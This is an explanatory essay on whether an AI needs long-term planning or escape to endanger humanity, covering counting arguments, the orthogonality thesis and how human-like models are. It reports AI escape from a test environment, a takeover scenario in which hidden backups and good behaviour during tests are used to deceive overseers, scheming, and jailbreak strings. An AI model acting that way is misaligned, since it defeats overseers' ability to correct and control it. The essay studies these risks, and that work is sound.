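# AI minds unlike human ones, and whether an AI must plan long-term or escape to threaten humanity

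## What is claimed, and the terms it uses

Some researchers think that artificial intelligence (AI) could cause human extinction or leave people permanently unable to decide their own future. Much of the research on this danger concerns an AI that secretly makes a plan spanning years and copies itself to computers abroad, where its developer cannot switch it off. A second kind of AI might do neither. It would plan only for its current task and stay in its developer's data centre, but it would be far better at engineering than any human, and companies and governments would have let it run much of the economy. The question is which of these two systems could end humanity.

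One view is that an AI can pose an extinction-level danger only if it plans long-term and escapes. If that is right, developers can test for those two things and worry much less where they are missing. Whether it is right depends on what "planning", "escape" and "danger" mean, and people use all three words loosely.

### Models, weights and agents

The systems in question are mostly AI models of the kind behind chatbots. A model is a computer program that turns inputs, such as a question, into outputs, such as an answer. Its response to an input depends on its weights, a very large collection of numbers set by training rather than by hand. Training is an automatic procedure that runs the model on examples and gradually adjusts the weights to improve its outputs. In reinforcement learning, one form of training, the developer scores the model's attempts at a task, and the procedure makes high-scoring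 behaviour more likely.

Developers therefore choose the examples and scores directly, but the behaviour only indirectly. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a review of the science by more than 100 experts, describes a simple case of this going wrong. Researchers trained a game-playing AI to collect a coin that always lay in the same place. When they moved the coin, the AI ignored it and went to the old place. A system is misaligned when its behaviour conflicts with what its developers intended, as it did here. The report uses "agent" for a system that can use tools, act on its surroundings and pursue goals with little or no human oversight.

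Saying that an AI has "goals" need not imply anything about an inner life. According to *Loss of control*, by the careers charity 80,000 Hours, what matters is whether a system behaves as though it were pursuing an objective: representing an outcome, planning how to reach it, and adapting when something gets in the way.

Exfiltration is the copying of a model's weights to computers its developer does not control. People worry about it because anyone with a copy of the weights can run the model. A human thief could copy them, and in principle the model could too. Escape is a broader term that covers any move by an AI system to run or act beyond the limits its operators set. 80,000 Hours describes OpenAI models that broke out of a closed test environment and into the systems of another company, Hugging Face, apparently because that was the best way to find the answers to a test.

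### What a necessary condition would give

The measles virus is a necessary condition of measles, because nobody catches the disease without it. It is not a sufficient condition, because many vaccinated people are exposed to the virus and stay well. Likewise, the claim that planning and escape are necessary for an AI catastrophe leaves open whether a system with both would do any harm.

Defenders of the claim that an AI must plan long-term or escape have to rule out every way it could threaten humanity without doing either, while a critic needs only one credible example. A detailed account of how a scheming, self-copying AI might take over cannot establish the claim, however convincing it is, because it doesn't show that there are no other routes.

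The word "and" is also ambiguous. On the strict reading, each condition is necessary, so a system that lacks either ability is safe. A looser reading is that a dangerous system needs at least one of the two. The economy-running system has neither, so if it is dangerous, the claim is false on both readings.

Few researchers say outright that an AI must plan long-term or escape to threaten humanity. Bengio and colleagues write that loss of control "would likely require" AI systems to operate autonomously over extended periods and carry out complex plans. They add that a system would have to keep running despite attempts to shut it down, for instance by copying its weights to new hardware or by fighting off the people trying to regain control. The word "likely" allows for exceptions, so one strange counterexample would not refute the view that most of the danger comes from systems that plan.

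In *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI*, Uuk, Koivula and colleagues (2026) grade the evidence for eight properties, including agency and autonomous replication. In their summary they describe all eight as "necessary for loss of control", but later they say only that the properties "contribute" to it, a much weaker claim. Carlsmith (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, is more cautious and doubts that any threshold of ability is both necessary and sufficient to make a system dangerous.

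A necessary condition is useful in practice because people can test whether a model is able to do a particular thing, while nobody can directly measure the probability of extinction. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, did a version of this when it worked with four leading developers to assess whether AI agents inside the companies could start a "rogue deployment", meaning a set of agents running autonomously without human knowledge or permission. Its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* concluded that the agents plausibly could start small rogue deployments but could not make them highly robust.

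Companies also cite missing abilities as reassurance. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) argues that misalignment risk is low, and the first claim in that argument is that the company's models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities. The report lists as one limitation that these capabilities might be stronger than the company believes.

Reassurance based on an AI lacking some ability can fail in two ways. First, the system may acquire the ability; METR expected rogue deployments to become substantially more robust within months. Repeated testing has some chance of catching this change. Second, the system may have been dangerous without the ability all along, and testing for the ability would not reveal that.

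### Three things called long-term planning

"Long-term planning" runs together three properties, and a system can have any one of them without the other two.

Planning ability is how long and complex a course of action a system can work out and carry through. Suppose someone asks a capable model for a twenty-year plan to build a railway. It writes a good one, covering land, finance and crews, and it could also do much of the office work. But its aim was to give a satisfactory answer, which it has now done, and in the next conversation it helps someone else with a recipe. Carlsmith would not count merely producing such a plan as "agentic planning", because the system did not produce it to choose actions that promote its own objectives.

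The second property is the goal horizon, which is how far into the future a system's motives extend. In a later essay, Carlsmith points out that a developer could lengthen it by accident if a model trained to be harmless came to interpret harmlessness as including the avoidance of harm in the distant future. A system can have a long goal horizon but little ability to act on it. For example, a weak chatbot might refuse a request because of what could happen to people a century from now, yet be unable to plan more than a few steps ahead or keep track of a long task.

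Staying on course means keeping to the same undertaking throughout a long task. A program that translates an archive one page at a time may do so for five years without ever planning past the current page. Each page is a short-term aim, meaning a goal that the program achieves or fails within one bounded task. Real cases are less clear. AlphaStar, an AI that plays the strategy game StarCraft, carries out flexible strategies over long stretches of play, but Carlsmith regards it as an open question how far it represents the long-term consequences of its actions.

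Sources differ on which of the three is necessary. Hadshar's *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI* (2023) lists among the preconditions that some systems "pursue goals consistently over long time periods", which mostly means staying on course. The condition in Bengio and colleagues combines planning ability with staying on course, but does not specify how far in the future the system's intended outcomes are. Carlsmith's later essay separates all three and requires each in the central case, including a goal horizon long enough for the system to gain power and then use it.

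80,000 Hours argues that AI systems are completing longer and longer tasks, that longer tasks involve longer plans, and that "in this sense" the systems will have long-term goals. This is a weak sense of the term. An agent that spends a month building a website can clearly plan a month's work, but its motives may extend no further than delivering the website. A chart of how long a task AI can complete is therefore evidence about planning ability and staying on course, but at best indirect evidence about the goal horizon.

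### Extinction, disempowerment and recoverable catastrophe

Extinction means that everyone dies. Disempowerment is the permanent loss of humanity's ability to steer its own future, whether or not people die. Philosophers often call both existential catastrophes. Hadshar, following the philosopher Toby Ord, defines an existential catastrophe as "the destruction of humanity's long-term potential". A recoverable catastrophe might kill millions of people and bring down governments, but the survivors could regain control and rebuild.

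"Loss of control" spans these categories. Bengio and colleagues define it as AI systems operating outside anyone's control where regaining control is "either extremely costly or impossible", so the term includes some disasters from which people would recover. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (2026) bases its classification on whether regaining control is extremely costly or impossible, and adds that even the impossible cases need not end in extinction, since humanity might survive on the margins. *The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025), which found no common and workable definition in the literature, grades cases by severity and by persistence, meaning how hard the consequences are to interrupt. The lowest grade, deviation, is neither severe nor persistent. Bounded loss of control is severe but possible to interrupt, and strict loss of control is both severe and persistent.

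A condition can be necessary for human disempowerment but not for extinction, or the reverse. Suppose an AI system in charge of a laboratory released something that killed everyone within weeks. Its operators could switch it off on the second day without preventing the deaths. Suppose instead that people survive but have lost power to the system. They stay powerless only as long as something prevents them from switching it off, so the system's ability to withstand a shutdown matters a great deal. Extinction, however, requires some means of killing everyone, which disempowerment does not. In a much-cited argument, Carlsmith concludes that AI systems may permanently disempower humanity, which he treats as an existential catastrophe in itself. The conditions in his argument are therefore conditions for disempowerment, and extinction might take fewer or more.

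Researchers also disagree about which disasters to include. In active loss of control, AI systems work against human oversight. In passive loss of control, people hand over so many decisions that their oversight has little effect, even if no system resists it. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* covers both. Bengio and colleagues analyze only the active kind, and Uuk and colleagues narrow the scope further, to systems that seek power. Agency will look necessary within that scope, because only some sort of agent can seek power. That conclusion does not apply to a system that runs much of the economy because people asked it to.

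### The usual story

Instrumental convergence is the claim that power and resources help with so many goals that agents with very different goals will seek them. It is the standard explanation for why a system built to write software or manage a company might try to gain power over people. Carlsmith treats it as an empirical claim, not a truth of logic, and gives a small example from OpenAI. Researchers there had two teams of simulated agents play hide-and-seek among movable blocks and ramps. They rewarded the hiders only for staying out of sight and the seekers only for seeing them, never for controlling the blocks or ramps. The hiders learned to wall themselves in with blocks, the seekers learned to get over the wall with a ramp, and the hiders then learned to take the ramp first and lock it away. It is unclear how much planning these agents did.

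To seek power over people by planning, a system also needs strategic awareness, which means understanding the world well enough to predict the effects of gaining or losing power. The Go-playing program AlphaGo plans ahead but lacks strategic awareness, because it models only the game.

In the common account of how humanity loses control, much as 80,000 Hours tells it, a company trains a very capable system to carry out long and valuable projects, and training leaves it with long-term goals (a long goal horizon) that the company did not intend. The system has enough strategic awareness to see that money, computing power and influence would serve those goals, and that people would retrain it or shut it down if they knew about the goals. So it behaves well in tests and waits until it has an overwhelming advantage, which takes planning ability and a lot of staying on course. The company runs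 millions of copies of it, which come to do much of the world's work. At some point the copies make themselves independent of their operators, for example by hiding backup copies in secure places, which is a form of escape. Once people can no longer stop them, they take over, and humanity ends up powerless or extinct. The account's argument for power-seeking starts from long-term goals, while hiding backup copies is one of several ways it lists to secure independence, along with recruiting human allies and gaining control of computing infrastructure.

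## The space of possible minds and the argument from its size

The AI in that account behaves much like a patient human conspirator, and some researchers think this picture is too human. They point out that human minds are a small part of mind design space, the set of all possible ways to build a mind, so a dangerous AI might take a form that nobody expects. Some also argue that the space is so large that a powerful AI will probably be dangerous, but the size of the space is not enough to support a claim about probability.

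### A space with structure

In 1984 the British philosopher and computer scientist Aaron Sloman published *The Structure of the Space of Possible Minds*. He wanted people to stop looking for a single line between things with minds and things without. In passages that the science writer Ball (2022) quotes in *The Book of Minds*, Sloman argues that the space has many discontinuities, rather than being a continuum or a simple division in two.

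A discontinuity is a difference between systems that can be crossed only by adding a new kind of mechanism. Making a thermostat more sensitive will never give it a memory of yesterday's weather, and giving it that memory will not enable it to compare two actions before choosing one. Minds also can't be ranked on a single scale from dim to bright. A chess program looks further ahead than any dog, but a dog can find its way home and tell its owner from a stranger, so it makes little sense to ask which is more advanced. Sloman proposed surveying what different systems can do and then explaining which mechanisms let them do it. Ball thinks this mapping has scarcely begun.

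In *Cognition spaces* (2026), Solé, Seoane and colleagues drew three maps of this kind: one for systems without brains, one for brains and artificial agents, and one for humans working with AI. The map of brainless systems arranges bacteria, slime moulds, lab-grown tissues and tiny robots made of living cells by the complexity of their layout, computation and development. The known systems form clusters separated by large empty regions. Solé and colleagues attribute the gaps to accidents of evolution, physical limits and the limits of current engineering, and think engineers could fill much of the empty space on this map.

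A slime mould, for example, can solve a maze without a plan. When there is food at certain points in the maze, the mould ends up joining the food by short paths, though nothing in it represents the maze or compares routes. The short paths form because the mould reinforces the tubes that carry a lot of fluid and the walls block other directions.

Solé and colleagues also note that distances on the map of brainless systems have no meaning, because it only places systems relative to one another. The argument from size requires knowing what fraction of possible minds lies in some region. The map can't show this, because without meaningful distances it has no meaningful areas either.

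Human-likeness, consciousness and ability are separate properties. *The Space of Possible Minds* (Shanahan, 2018) imagines an AI that is aware of its surroundings but feels no emotion and cannot suffer. *Palatable Conceptions of Disembodied Being* (Shanahan, 2025) plots minds by how human-like they are and by their capacity for consciousness. A brick sits at the bottom of both scales. The region for beings that are highly conscious but hardly human-like is empty, and Shanahan calls it the "void of inscrutability". Shanahan argues that the concept of consciousness would not apply to a being if people could make no sense of anything it did. Chatbots sit near the edge of this void. They use language as people do, but in other respects they are stranger than a bee or an octopus, which have bodies and share ancestors with humans.

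Shanahan offers the diagram as a rhetorical device and admits that it would not survive close philosophical scrutiny, but it helps show that neither scale measures danger. An inscrutable system could sit beside the brick on both scales and still behave in ways as complex as a human society. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, holds a related view about intelligence. According to *Xeno-Interpretability* (2026), he calls advanced AI an "alien mind" and denies that it can be compared with human intelligence on a single scale, because a system can exceed people in some respects and simply be different in others.

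### Minds as programs

Yampolskiy (2014), in *The Universe of Minds*, described the space of minds mathematically by treating every mind as a piece of software. If minds are physical processes, then an accurate enough simulation of a human brain would be a mind, and that simulation is a computer program. A computer stores a program as a string of ones and zeros, which can also be read as a whole number. So every mind has its own number, although many numbers do not encode a mind.

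It follows that there are infinitely many minds, because a mind whose favourite number is N can be copied with the favourite changed to N + 1, and this can be repeated without end. The infinity is countable, so the minds could in principle be put in a numbered list. There is a smallest mind, but no largest one unless physics limits the size of the computer. A simple program could generate every mind by going through the whole numbers and keeping those that encode minds, if it could tell which ones do, but no general method can decide this for every program. Yampolskiy also argues that some minds are beyond full human understanding, because a human brain has a finite number of possible states and some minds have far more.

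This method counts minds as different even when they are nearly the same. Two minds that differ only in their favourite number would behave identically in almost every situation, so an endless supply of them adds very little variety. Yampolskiy's other proof of infinity puts a delay after each step of computation, one nanosecond for one mind, two for the next and so on, which only produces the same mind at different speeds. The result about understanding is also weaker than it sounds. Nobody can follow every molecule of steam in a boiler, but engineers know what will make a boiler burst. People who build an AI mainly want to know a few things about it, such as whether it would ever attack them, and the number of its possible states doesn't determine whether they can find out.

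### Two to the trillionth power

The best-known picture of the space of possible minds comes from Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which argues for halting the development of advanced AI. In *The Design Space of Minds-in-General*, Yudkowsky (2008) puts all humans inside a tiny dot, arguing that members of a sexually reproducing species cannot differ very much. Enhanced humans form a region around the dot, everything they might grow into forms a larger one around that, and all other minds fill the rest of a huge sphere. Two AIs might have less in common with each other than a person has with a petunia. Yudkowsky calls it a trick question to ask what AIs will do, because the word "AI" covers nearly the whole sphere.

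The essay then considers only the minds that someone could specify in a trillion bits or fewer, a bit being a single one or zero. There are 2<sup>1,000,000,000,000</sup> ways to set a trillion bits, a number about 300 billion digits long. The claim "all minds do X" has that many chances to be false, because a single exception refutes it. The claim "some mind does X" has just as many chances to be true, since it needs only one example. Yudkowsky advises against saying either that all minds do something or that none do.

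The exact number hardly matters. Arbital's *Mind design space is wide*, an entry in an online reference work, makes the same point with a billion either-or design choices. The word "chances" is a bigger problem, because it suggests that the strings are independent of one another, like lottery tickets. Many of the strings are not minds at all, and a single fact can determine the answer for all the rest. If physics forbids sending a signal faster than light, then no mind sends one, however many minds there are. Yudkowsky allows for something like this by speaking only of "almost any" logically consistent property.

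It does follow that no argument persuades every possible mind. If a mind accepts the best argument anyone has written against killing people, an engineer could add a rule to its design that makes it ignore that argument. The altered design is also a possible mind, and the argument doesn't persuade it. So we can't rely for safety on the claim that any sufficiently intelligent AI would come to see that murder is wrong. Whether an AI would come to see this depends on how it works.

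The fact that a mind is possible doesn't show how likely it is to exist. One possible 300-page book consists entirely of the letter Q, but nobody expects to find it in a shop, because authors don't write that way. The same logic shows that some possible mind is enormously capable and entirely devoted to human welfare, provided that such a mind is consistent. Arbital draws a similarly hopeful conclusion, that if most designs have a property people dislike, engineers may be able to find a special design without it.

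### From a large space to a dangerous AI

The argument that the size of the space makes AI dangerous has three premises and a conclusion:

1. The space of possible minds is vast.
2. Few of the minds in it care about human welfare.
3. Developers choose among these minds without understanding what they are choosing.
4. So they will probably get a mind that does not care about human welfare.

An argument for extinction also needs the premises that the mind is powerful and that it would gain by taking resources or control from people. Instrumental convergence is meant to support the second premise.

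People rarely state the argument this baldly, but Gyges, in *Counting Arguments and AI*, quotes several passages by Yudkowsky that come close. In one from 2013, Yudkowsky imagines a superintelligence, an AI far more capable than any human, "with a randomly generated utility function", meaning a random ranking of outcomes from best to worst. He expected it to do nothing that people would find worthwhile. In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, MIRI's president, write that a mature AI's preferences are "vanishingly unlikely to be aligned with our own", however its developers train it.

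People who claim that few minds care about people usually cite the orthogonality thesis, which Bostrom (2012) named and defended in *The Superintelligent Will*. The thesis holds, with some caveats, that an agent with more or less any level of intelligence can have more or less any final goal. A final goal is something the agent wants for its own sake. The standard example is an AI that wants only to make as many paperclips as possible. It could be brilliant at physics and understand why people object to its turning the planet into paperclips, but it would do so anyway.

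Armstrong (2013), in *General Purpose Intelligence*, argues for a narrower version in three steps. The first is that superintelligent agents with essentially any goals could exist in our universe, both in theory and as physical machines. The second is that if humans can build AIs of human-level intelligence at all, they can give them an extremely broad range of goals. The third extends this to any superintelligence that humans could build, directly or through other machines. This version is more relevant to risk than a claim about every conceivable mind because it concerns minds that humans could build, but it leaves open which ones they are likely to build.

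*The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) rejects the separation on which the thesis depends. Classical decision theory treats what an agent knows and what it wants as independent variables, but the paper argues that evolution produced the two together. What an organism learns depends on what it needs to survive and flourish, so its intelligence is full of values from the start. This is a fair objection to the idea of a mind that could be given any goal. It is weaker as reassurance, because the values bound up with a mind's intelligence need not include the welfare of others, just as a hawk's do not include the welfare of mice.

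Even if the orthogonality thesis is true, it doesn't show that few possible minds care about people. Under the thesis, any level of intelligence can go with any goal. That removes one reason for optimism, the hope that intelligence brings kindness, but it also means that a mind at any level of intelligence could be kind. To show that kind minds are few, one has to compare the number of goals that include caring about people with the number that don't. The common argument is that human welfare is one very specific goal among endless others. In a passage that Gyges quotes, Yudkowsky and Soares go further. They argue that even an AI with some interest in people might prefer to change them, much as humans turned wolves into dogs, because people as they are would probably not be its favourite of all the things it could make.

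*Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025) uses the thesis more cautiously. Training a very capable system does not guarantee that it will have any particular final goal, such as human welfare or an aversion to power. If most goals give an agent some reason to seek power, developers should not be *extremely* confident, before deploying their system, that it won't seek power. This gives them a reason to hesitate, but it is a much weaker claim than "vanishingly unlikely".

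The claim that developers choose blindly is partly true, because they shape a system's behaviour only indirectly. But they can observe that behaviour during training and change the training. Gyges adds that they can read a model's internal state directly, which nobody can do with a brain. That state is a very large collection of numbers, though, and developers can read the numbers without understanding what they do.

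### Which minds training can reach

Suppose there are a million possible designs and 99% of them are unsafe, so a design drawn at random would have a 99% chance of being unsafe. Now suppose that training, with the methods and data developers actually have, can produce only 100 of these designs, and that 10 of those 100 are unsafe. If training is equally likely to produce each of the 100, the chance of an unsafe AI is 10%, no matter how many of the other 999,900 designs are unsafe.

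The reachable designs could also be worse than the rest. If all 100 were unsafe, the chance of an unsafe design would be 100%, higher than the count over the whole space suggests. The reachable designs also need not be equally likely. Suppose 10 are unsafe and 90 are safe, but training is nine times as likely to end in any given unsafe design as in any given safe one. The 10 unsafe designs would then together be as likely as the 90 safe ones, and the chance would be 50%. The relevant number is therefore how often training ends in an unsafe design, which cannot be found by counting designs.

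A defender of the argument might reply that, since nobody knows which minds training will reach, it is reasonable to treat them all as equally likely. Philosophers call this the principle of indifference. Bertrand's paradox, an old puzzle that *Counting arguments in AI safety* (2026) applies to AI, shows what is wrong with it. In the puzzle, a triangle with equal sides sits inside a circle with its corners on the edge, and someone draws a "random" chord, a straight line between two points on the circle. The problem is to find how likely the chord is to be longer than a side of the triangle.

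The chance that a random chord of a circle is longer than a side of an equilateral triangle inscribed in it depends on how one picks the chord. If the chord joins two random points on the circle, the chance is 1/3, because with a corner of the triangle at one end, the other end must fall on the third of the circle between the two opposite corners. If one picks a random point on a radius and draws the chord at right angles to the radius there, the chance is 1/2, because the point must lie in the half nearer the centre. If the chord's midpoint is a random point inside the circle, the chance is 1/4, because the midpoint must fall within a smaller circle that has a quarter of the area. The answers differ even though each method treats the possibilities evenly. "A random mind" is no better defined, because counting over programs, goals or the settings of a neural network could give different answers,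 and nobody has shown that one of these counts is the right one.

A commenter on the post objected that almost any sensible way of counting would leave friendly minds as a tiny fraction, unless someone deliberately built friendliness into the method. The author replied that, of all the possible strands of DNA that would produce a creature at least as clever as a mouse, perhaps only a tiny fraction would give it legs. Yet clever animals with legs are common, because evolution favoured legs. Nobody knows how hard it is to set up training that similarly favours leaving people alone, and this cannot be worked out by counting possible minds.

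### What neural networks do in practice

There is direct evidence that training does not pick evenly among the options. *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom* (Belrose and Pope, 2024) replies to a report by Carlsmith on scheming, in which an AI behaves well during training so that it can gain power later. Carlsmith observed that an honest system needs fairly specific goals to score well in training, whereas a schemer can do so with almost any long-term goal. In that sense there are "more" schemers, which is a reason to expect training to produce one.

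Belrose and Pope built a parallel argument with a false conclusion. A neural network overfits when it does well on its training examples and badly on new ones. A network must compute something fairly specific to do well on new examples, whereas an overfitting network can give nearly any answer to them. By this argument, there are "more" overfitting networks, so training should nearly always produce one.

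In one experiment they cite, researchers trained a network to add two numbers of up to four digits. There are 100 million such problems and 19,999 possible sums, so there are 19,999<sup>100,000,000</sup> ways to assign sums to problems, a number with about 430 million digits. The researchers trained the network on 992 problems. Counting only the assignments that get those 992 right shortens the number by only about 4,300 digits. Nearly all of these assignments get nearly all the other problems wrong, but the network still learned to add.

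Bad networks can also be made. In work that Belrose and Pope describe, researchers rewarded a network for failing on examples outside its training set, and it became nearly perfect on the training examples but no better than chance on others. Many such networks lay close to the one that ordinary training found, which got 98.5% of new examples right even though the training process was given no information about where the bad networks were.

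The parallel undermines any argument that an outcome is more likely just because there are more ways for it to occur. It does not by itself make scheming improbable, since there may be better arguments for expecting it. Belrose and Pope put the chance that scheming will arise on its own at perhaps 0.1% or less, and they need further reasons for that estimate. One is that neural networks tend to learn functions whose outputs change little when the inputs change little, whereas a schemer must change its behaviour drastically on a subtle sign that it could now succeed. This is a reason to expect less scheming, but it seems weak support for so low an estimate.

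Pope (2023), in *My Objections to "We're All Gonna Die with Eliezer Yudkowsky"*, expects the powerful minds that people could build soon to occupy only a thin region of the space of possible minds. Real data rarely fill a space of possibilities evenly. For example, colouring the dots of a screen at random almost always produces static, because very few arrangements look like a photograph of anything. Pope argues that few learning methods work well, and that those that do resemble the brain's, with a lot of prediction and a smaller amount of learning from reward. Most of the training data is human writing, which makes the resulting minds even more human-like. As evidence that similar training leads to similar results, Pope cites an experiment in which researchers trained an image classifier by adjusting only 40 numbers, although the network had nearly 30 million.

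Forty is a small number of dimensions, but with ten settings for each there are 10<sup>40</sup> combinations, so a thin region can still hold a lot of variety. The experiment was also about image recognition, and two systems that represent the world in the same way may still have different goals, as a doctor and a poisoner may have learned from the same textbook. On goals, Pope argues that developers can most easily instil tendencies for which they have many examples. Human writing is full of people acting on human values and contains nobody whose only goal is to duplicate a strawberry cell by cell, but it also contains plenty of cruelty and fraud. At the time, Pope put the chance of doom at around 5%, which is low for someone in this debate but not negligible.

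Gyges compares the argument from size with a creationist argument that no working protein could arise by chance, because so few of the possible amino acid sequences work. That argument wrongly assumes that evolution starts from nothing each time. Things that work tend to resemble other things that work, and evolution moves among them in small steps. For example, the human proteins for seeing red and green are about 96% alike, so getting from one to the other is fairly easy. AI developers do something similar when they start from human data and earlier models. Gyges thinks they would go badly wrong only if they misjudged how large a step they had taken or how well they understood their existing systems.

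This explains well why a vast space need not make a search hopeless. But a search in small steps moves toward whatever is selected for, and evolution produced tapeworms as well as eyes. The outcome then depends on whether developers reward what they actually want. Gyges concedes part of this, noting that some training aims, such as pure mathematics, involve no human values, and that a system that learned only from them would be hard to guide by such values. Gyges thinks careless developers could cause a disaster, but that nothing makes one inevitable.

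### Good behaviour and hidden motives

Steven Byrnes defends the argument against the comparison with overfitting in a comment on the essay by Belrose and Pope. He says a sensible count gives more weight to simple possibilities. Simple functions correspond to more settings of a network, so a weighted count correctly predicts that networks will learn to add. But it gives no reason to expect that a system will aim to help people, because that is one of a great many possible goals and nothing suggests it is the simplest.

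Byrnes also argues that a capable enough system would give the right answers in training whatever its goal was. Suppose one cashier is honest and another intends to steal on the first day that the security camera fails. While the camera works, both tills balance every evening, so even a year of records won't show which cashier is honest. Similarly, training and testing can correct what a system does in the cases developers try, but the system could still have any of many motives. This problem doesn't arise for a network that learns addition, because it doesn't plan how to act when nobody is checking.

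Belrose and Pope answer that talk of goals is only a way of describing patterns of behaviour, so a system that behaves well in every situation it is likely to meet has good goals in every sense that matters in practice. But a system may meet a real opportunity to take power from people, and developers cannot safely include one in training. They can stage a fake one, but that only works if the system cannot tell it is fake. How much this matters depends on whether systems come to scheme at all. Byrnes grants that if there are other reasons to rule scheming out, counting arguments provide negligible evidence of doom.

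One experiment gives the optimists some support. A reader of the same essay recalls that the game-playing AI that went to the coin's old place learned to go for the coin itself once the researchers moved the coin in just a couple of percent of the training games. Countless odd rules would also have fitted those games, but the AI learned the one the researchers wanted. However, they knew what had gone wrong and could easily make the games that corrected it.

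Suppose training is equally likely to produce any of 100 designs, 10 of which are unsafe. Developers test the result and discard it if it fails, and the tests catch 8 of the unsafe designs and reject none of the safe ones. Of the 92 designs that pass, 2 are unsafe, so a system that passes has about a 2% chance of being unsafe. But if the unsafe designs can recognize a test and behave well in it, all 10 pass and the chance stays at 10%. Better testing reduces the risk only to the extent that unsafe systems behave unsafely when tested.

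Yudkowsky has also given a reason to expect goals to go wrong more easily than abilities. Someone with false beliefs about bridges will build bridges that fall down, and those failures correct the beliefs. Nothing in the world corrects goals in that way, and an AI with a strange goal can be an excellent engineer. Gyges calls this a better argument, but still a counting argument, because it depends on there being "unbounded degrees of freedom" in what a system might want. It does at least address how training works. But training on human preferences corrects goals to some extent, and experiments are needed to measure how strongly.

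In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Soares use an analogy to evolution to support their claim that methods resembling today's will produce AIs with alien preferences, and that these AIs will kill everyone as a side effect of pursuing them. This is a prediction about particular methods, so unlike the argument from size, it does not depend on drawing a mind at random. In *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025) object that the book's arguments do not rest on evidence and offer no theory that data could refute. The objection has some force, because anyone who predicts what training will produce should be able to name results that would count against the prediction, and the size of the space of possible minds provides no such results.

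Counting is more defensible as a starting point. One commenter on *Counting arguments in AI safety* suggested that a random superintelligent neural network might have less than one chance in 10<sup>9,999</sup> of being friendly, that learning from human text might raise the chance to around 20%, and that further training might raise it to perhaps 50%. The commenter made these numbers up for illustration. Nearly all of the increase in this example comes from facts about training, so two people who disagree about training will reach very different estimates even if they agree about the size of the space.

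### Limits, drives and warning signs

The size of the space does give us good reason to distrust predictions about an AI that come from imagining what we would do in its place. Yudkowsky thinks that people who feel sure what an AI would do have usually made their prediction this way. The method works fairly well for other people, because they have the same kind of brain. With an AI, it may mislead us about what the system can do, what motivates it, and how anyone would notice.

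An AI may not share human limits. A person who plots against a government gets tired, forgets things and can be in only one place. Shanahan notes that one can pause a language model between two words for any length of time without affecting what it writes next. A developer can run many copies of it at once. An AI may also combine abilities differently from a human. Someone who can design a new virus can normally hold a conversation and manage a diary, so people tend to take weakness at the easy tasks as a sign of weakness at the hard one. If Pachocki is right that no single scale fits machine intelligence, that inference is unreliable for AI.

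People also look for human motives, such as ambition, greed, fear or revenge. Belrose and Pope describe an imaginary hospital system that asks a language model for many possible plans for operations and picks the one that a second program rates least likely to lead to a malpractice suit. They argue that such a system would not start scheming, however many plans it searched. It would be more likely to find odd plans that exploit flaws in the second program, such as having staff clean the operating room constantly and never operate. Patients would then go without their operations, even though the system had no wish to harm anyone and no interest in power.

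Warning signs are harder to think about, because the familiar ones come from watching people. A human conspirator usually has to recruit others, gather money and keep a secret for a long time, and any of these can give the plot away. The AI that ran to the coin's old place gave no sign of trouble while the coin stayed put, though it was hiding nothing. Long-term planning and escape may also be warning signs drawn from human cases. A prisoner who wanted to overthrow a government would have to get out and then prepare for years. An AI that already runs a country's power stations is in a different position. The possibility of strange minds doesn't show that such an AI could threaten humanity without a plan or an escape, but it does mean that nobody should settle the question by imagining what a human prisoner would need.

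## How human-like present AI systems are

Researchers can examine existing AI systems, though not the whole space of possible minds. If these systems are like people, a dangerous one may show familiar motives, such as ambition or resentment, that developers can look for. Otherwise, tests designed to catch human-like plots could miss the danger. A system can be human-like in at least five ways: it can behave as people do, represent the world as they do, compute by the same methods, be good and bad at the same tasks, or have similar motives. It may be human-like in some of these ways and not in others.

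### Outward behaviour

Today's leading systems start out as language models. In pre-training, the first stage of training, a model learns to predict how a piece of text continues. People wrote most of this text, and a model can more easily predict the next line of a story or a forum argument if it represents what the people in it believe and want. Developers then train the model further to answer as a helpful assistant.

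The resulting assistants often behave as though they were human. Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026), who work at Anthropic, give several examples in *The Persona Selection Model*. Asked why humans crave sugar, one of Anthropic's Claude models wrote about "our ancestors" and "our biology". Another Claude model, put in charge of vending machines, promised to deliver a customer's order in person, wearing a blazer and a red tie. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro sometimes expressed panic while playing Pokémon, and its reasoning seemed to get worse when it did. It is hard to see why a developer would reward panic, so it probably comes from the human writing in the model's training data.

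The human-sounding writing of present AI systems is good evidence of what they learned from but weak evidence of how they work, because a system that predicts human writing well will sound human whatever mechanism it uses.

Models also behave in some ways that don't seem human. Some strings of near-gibberish can make a model comply with a harmful request that it would otherwise refuse. When asked whether 3 + 5 = 8, Claude Haiku 4.5 concluded in its private reasoning that the equation was correct, answered that it wasn't, and then corrected itself. Marks and colleagues compare such cases to a novelist who wants to write a clever character but doesn't know enough to do it. That may well be right, but it makes their account harder to refute, because almost any strange behaviour could be attributed to poor execution.

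### Internal representations

A model turns each sentence or picture into a long list of numbers, called a representation. Researchers can compare two models by checking whether inputs with similar representations in one also have similar representations in the other. In 2024 Huh and colleagues proposed the Platonic Representation Hypothesis, which holds that as models become more capable, their representations converge on a shared statistical model of reality, even when one model learned from pictures and another from text. *Brain-Language Model Alignment* (2025) extends the idea to brains. If brains also approximate that reality, whatever makes models converge should make them more brain-like. Some of the likeness between AI and people would then come from the world they both represent, and an AI that had never seen human writing might share that likeness.

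The evidence for convergence is weaker than it first looked. Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, found two ways in which large models can seem alike by accident. Larger models represent each input as a longer list of numbers, and longer lists give higher similarity scores even when the inputs are unrelated. Researchers also tend to report the best match between any layer (stage of processing) of one model and any layer of the other, and deeper models have more pairs to try, so a high score by chance is more likely. When Gröger and colleagues corrected for the similarity that appeared even with shuffled inputs, most of the convergence in overall structure disappeared. The models still tended to place the same inputs near each other, but not at the same distances. Similarly, two maps can both show Leeds as the nearest city to Bradford but put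 it at different distances.

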